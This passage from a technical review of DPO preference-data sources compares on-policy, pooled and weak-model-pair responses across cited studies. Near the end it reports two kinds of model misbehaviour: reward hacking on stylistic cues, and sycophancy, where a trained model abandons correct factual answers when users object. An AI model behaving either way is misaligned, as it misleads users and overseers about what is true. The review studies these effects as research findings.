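| Zephyr 7B, SFT only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Zephyr after a round on its own responses | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |

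Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and needs varied responses to train on. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it needs good responses, and the ones it generates itself are often the best available.

Their test for telling the stages apart uses the last column. For each prompt, PairRM compares two responses from the model with two from the existing dataset. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the dataset. (The paper prints the score as the dataset's share of wins, but its algorithm and conclusions require the model's share.) Sun and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across the five models, the test chose the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although some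 of the differences were below one point.

The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. PairRM, the test's judge, preferred Zephyr's responses to UltraFeedback's 58% of the time, but the model learned more from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr's responses won only 46% of the time in a separate comparison that adjusted for length, so the test can fail when its judge overrates a source.

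Sun and colleagues also ran a control experiment that helps separate the possible causes. They trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. The table shows the gains in points.

| Who wrote the responses | Gain for the SFT model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool | 12.7 | 3.0 |
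| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

For the SFT model, neither better responses nor its own responses worked as well as the varied pool. After the first round, Llama's responses gave about two-thirds of the gain from Zephyr's own, so response quality accounted for much of the benefit of on-policy data. Similarity to the trained model may explain the remaining four points, but without the length adjustment the win rates are nearly equal (37.0% and 36.9%).

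"Variety" in this experiment includes both a wider range of responses and, probably, larger differences in quality within pairs, because the pool has 17 models instead of one. The order of the rounds fits the theory of on-policy coverage, which requires the first batch to contain some information about the target. The regret-based account, in which DPO is exact when the trained model wrote the data, does not explain why Zephyr would learn more from other models. But PairRM received only the texts, so its labels could not depend on which model wrote them in the way that account assumes.

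### How much the chosen response matters

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a reward model had ranked from best to worst. When they always rejected the worst response, improving the chosen one from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response, changing the rejected one only moved the score between 33.6% and 36.5%. The quality of the chosen response also mattered more in a smaller dataset built from OpenAssistant prompts.

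When the chosen responses were kept identical, widening the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.3 to 4.5 points on the reward model's scale added 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. In a better dataset, widening it from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added between 7 and 9 points.

The ratio p_w/p_l from the previous section may explain this. Suppose two sources of rejected responses differ only in how they spread probability over bad responses, which the source of chosen responses rarely writes. Each good response then has the same ratio with either source, so replacing one with the other barely affects what the model learns about good responses.

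Using responses similar to the trained model's own helped too, especially when the chosen responses were good. Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses with the model's own. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share of on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4%, while with low-quality ones it rose from 25.8% to 27.7%. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. The gains fit the coverage account, since the new pairs train the model against mistakes it makes, but they could also reflect a larger difference in style between the two sources.

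### Two weak models can teach a stronger one

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports results that seem to contradict Pan and colleagues. Its simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings Llama 3.2 3B wrote per response, which was normally about six. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to one.

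An objective that imitated the preferred source, or averaged the two sources, would have produced two or three headings. DPO instead pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the sources, far beyond the data. The ratio derivation predicts this direction but does not cover responses with 80 headings, which neither source wrote. That part of the result depends on how the network generalised, as in the earlier example where two responses with shared features determined the reward of a third.

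The same paper applies the idea to ordinary training. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones, and no judge compared them. Training on these pairs raised the Tülu 3 8B SFT model's average across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the Tülu model before preference training.

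The researchers then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, always preferring the larger one:

- **The gap:** Performance rose with the average difference in quality until this reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.
- **Chosen responses much worse than the student's:** The 1.5B model's average was 11 points below the student's. Preferring its responses to those of the 0.5B model added only 2.1 points.
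- **Both responses much better than the student's:** Preferring the 72B model to the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. The probabilities of both responses fell, so training may have suppressed good behaviour.

The last result fits the coverage account, in which the loss for a pair does not determine where the lost probability goes. High absolute quality in the responses cannot prevent this.

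A theorem about logistic regression shows how a weak pair can point a stronger student in the right direction. Each model is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its cosine with the true direction. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 for the student, 0.6 for the better teacher and 0.4 for the worse one, which means accuracies of about 80%, 70% and 63%. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers. It can improve the student if

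(0.6 − 0.4)(1 − 0.8²) > 0.8 × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The condition holds when the overlap is below 0.09. If all the errors point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the overlap is typically about 0.02. Real models that learned from similar data may share errors, so theirs could be larger. Even when the condition holds, training for too long makes the student fit the teachers' errors.

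### Can both findings be right?

Both groups trained the same SFT model, so the disagreement does not come from the student. Much of it may come from differences in the range of response quality they tested. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also finds that improving the chosen responses helps while they are worse than the student's own, but helps little once they are as good. Many of the lower-ranked responses in Pan and colleagues' data are probably worse than the student's, because UltraFeedback's pool includes some weak models.

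Similarly, the gap may have mattered little in their tests because most of their pairs already had one large enough for the benefit to level off. Nobody can check this from the published numbers, because one group measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's ratings.

The benchmarks also differ. Improving the chosen responses raised Pan and colleagues' scores by almost 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only one to six points on the other four benchmarks, while the delta-learning results are averages across 11 benchmarks. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs gave 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got from their best responses. The Qwen dataset had more than six times as many prompts, which may have compensated for its weaker responses.

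The strongest claim in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* is that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well the trained model can perform. In Pan and colleagues' supporting experiment, the model being trained kept generating new rejected responses. DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses scored 35.8%. The ratio formula predicts this similarity only when the model being trained generates the rejected responses. If they come from a fixed, weaker source, DPO can move the model past the source of the chosen responses.

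*Olmo 3* reports an experiment in which a 7B student averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks and Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2. Further supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses lowered the student's score to 64.5, while training it to prefer them to responses from Qwen3 0.6B raised its score to 72.9. Qwen3 32B's responses were therefore not good examples for this student to imitate, even though the model was stronger. The Olmo team suspects that the student had already learned from better responses.

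A decisive experiment would use responses below, at and above the student's level, and test each set with several gaps measured on the same scale. It would also keep the number of writers constant, because changing the writer can alter style as well as quality.

### Does the better response have to be correct?

Delta learning also works for mathematical reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on two kinds of preference pair. In one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions, and the preferred one was the one a checker marked correct. In the other, the preferred solution came from the 7B version of s1, a weaker model family, and the rejected one came from the 3B version, with no check on either. The two datasets gave similar gains in mathematics, although supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions made the student model worse.

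Using stronger models to generate the chosen responses brought little further improvement in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and coding. As the chosen model grew from s1-7B to s1-32B, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in how logically their steps followed rose from 0.96 to 2.0 on a five-point scale. Because the rejected model stayed the same, the quality of the chosen responses rose together with the gap, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them helped.

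In another test, one model wrote all the solutions and the researchers chose pairs by whether the final answers were right. Training the student to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from 71.1% to 73.0%, but every other combination also helped, including preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones. If correctness were the only difference that mattered, reversing the labels should have made the student worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. However, scores differed by only 1.1 points across the combinations, and some of the gain may come from DPO on any pairs of this kind.

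### When the source gives away the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2026) found much worse results with a single pair of models. They started from the preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in which a judge had ranked responses from a pool of models, and had fixed pairs of models rewrite the responses. Training on the original data raised the SFT model's average from 38.8% to 43.6%, while training on the fixed pairs' responses lowered it from 38.8% by 0.1 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data.

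Their explanation is that style predicts the label. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen source's responses and p_r of the rejected source's. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it can't decide, finds the chosen response with probability

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

In the earlier example, where one model opens 60% of its responses with "Certainly!" and the other opens 20% that way, the opening alone identifies the chosen response in 70% of pairs. More data from the same two models does not change that figure. When responses come from a pool of models, those from the models that use the opening more often may be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, which makes the opening a less reliable sign of the chosen response.

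Responses from Qwen3 4B were longer than those from Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of response pairs. The paired OLMo 2 models wrote responses of almost the same length, but for one of these model pairs, a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text, ranked a chosen answer to a mathematics problem above a rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so every time.

Curci and colleagues also found that the trained models identified the preferred response much more often in single-pair data but did no better on benchmarks. They interpret this as reward hacking, but a larger gap in quality would also make the pairs easier to tell apart. They tested diversity more directly by replacing the fixed pairs with responses from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores without a judge. This raised the average gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma 2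 2B. It helped one of the other two models a little and the last not at all. The judged data still did much better, so style explains at most part of the deficit.

These results conflict with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where a single pair matched the judged data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (55.0 against 54.8). The two experiments differed in student size and source models. Neither the ratio formula nor the theorem about two teachers implies that a quality gap always outweighs the other differences between sources, so both outcomes are possible.

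Two models from the same family do not always differ in a useful way either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to prefer responses from the 7B version of ZeroSearch, a search model, to those from the 3B version. Qwen3-8B's F1 score on a set of multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points. According to the paper, this was probably because the two ZeroSearch versions had trained with different simulated search engines and learned different skills.

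### What developers mix, and what comes with it

For their reasoning model, the Olmo 3 developers used only the Qwen pair, on 200,000 prompts, because too few open models produced reasoning traces to make a varied pool. They filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, because they thought a mistake in a rejected response could be a useful contrast. The benefit of the DPO stage lasted through later reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the 7B model averaged 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it, in a single run of each.

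The preference data for Olmo 3's general chat model combine 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). *Olmo 3* reports that the judged pairs and the Qwen pairs bring complementary gains. Other developers have a jury of models choose between their own SFT model's responses and existing reference answers, which combines on-policy data with a check on quality.

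The Qwen half of the Olmo chat data also made the model more likely to abandon a correct answer to a factual question when the user objected. Blank and colleagues found that the 7B model did this 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When the researchers reversed the Qwen labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

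Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of source models, and the log ratio of the two sources' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This is the best direct evidence for the ratio derivation in realistic training. Imitation explains less, because supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other objectives that contrast good and bad responses, including IPO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO.

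The match with the formula is still indirect, because the formula concerns the responses in the dataset, and those contained no examples of the habit. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. The students must have generalised from subtler differences between the two Qwen models. Larger models also tend to give in more often, so other effects of size may contribute to the correlation.

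Cleaning the data afterwards is difficult for the same reason. Blank and colleagues traced behaviour back to training examples, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect. A developer can instead measure the source models' habits before generating any responses, and avoid always choosing the model with the worse habit.
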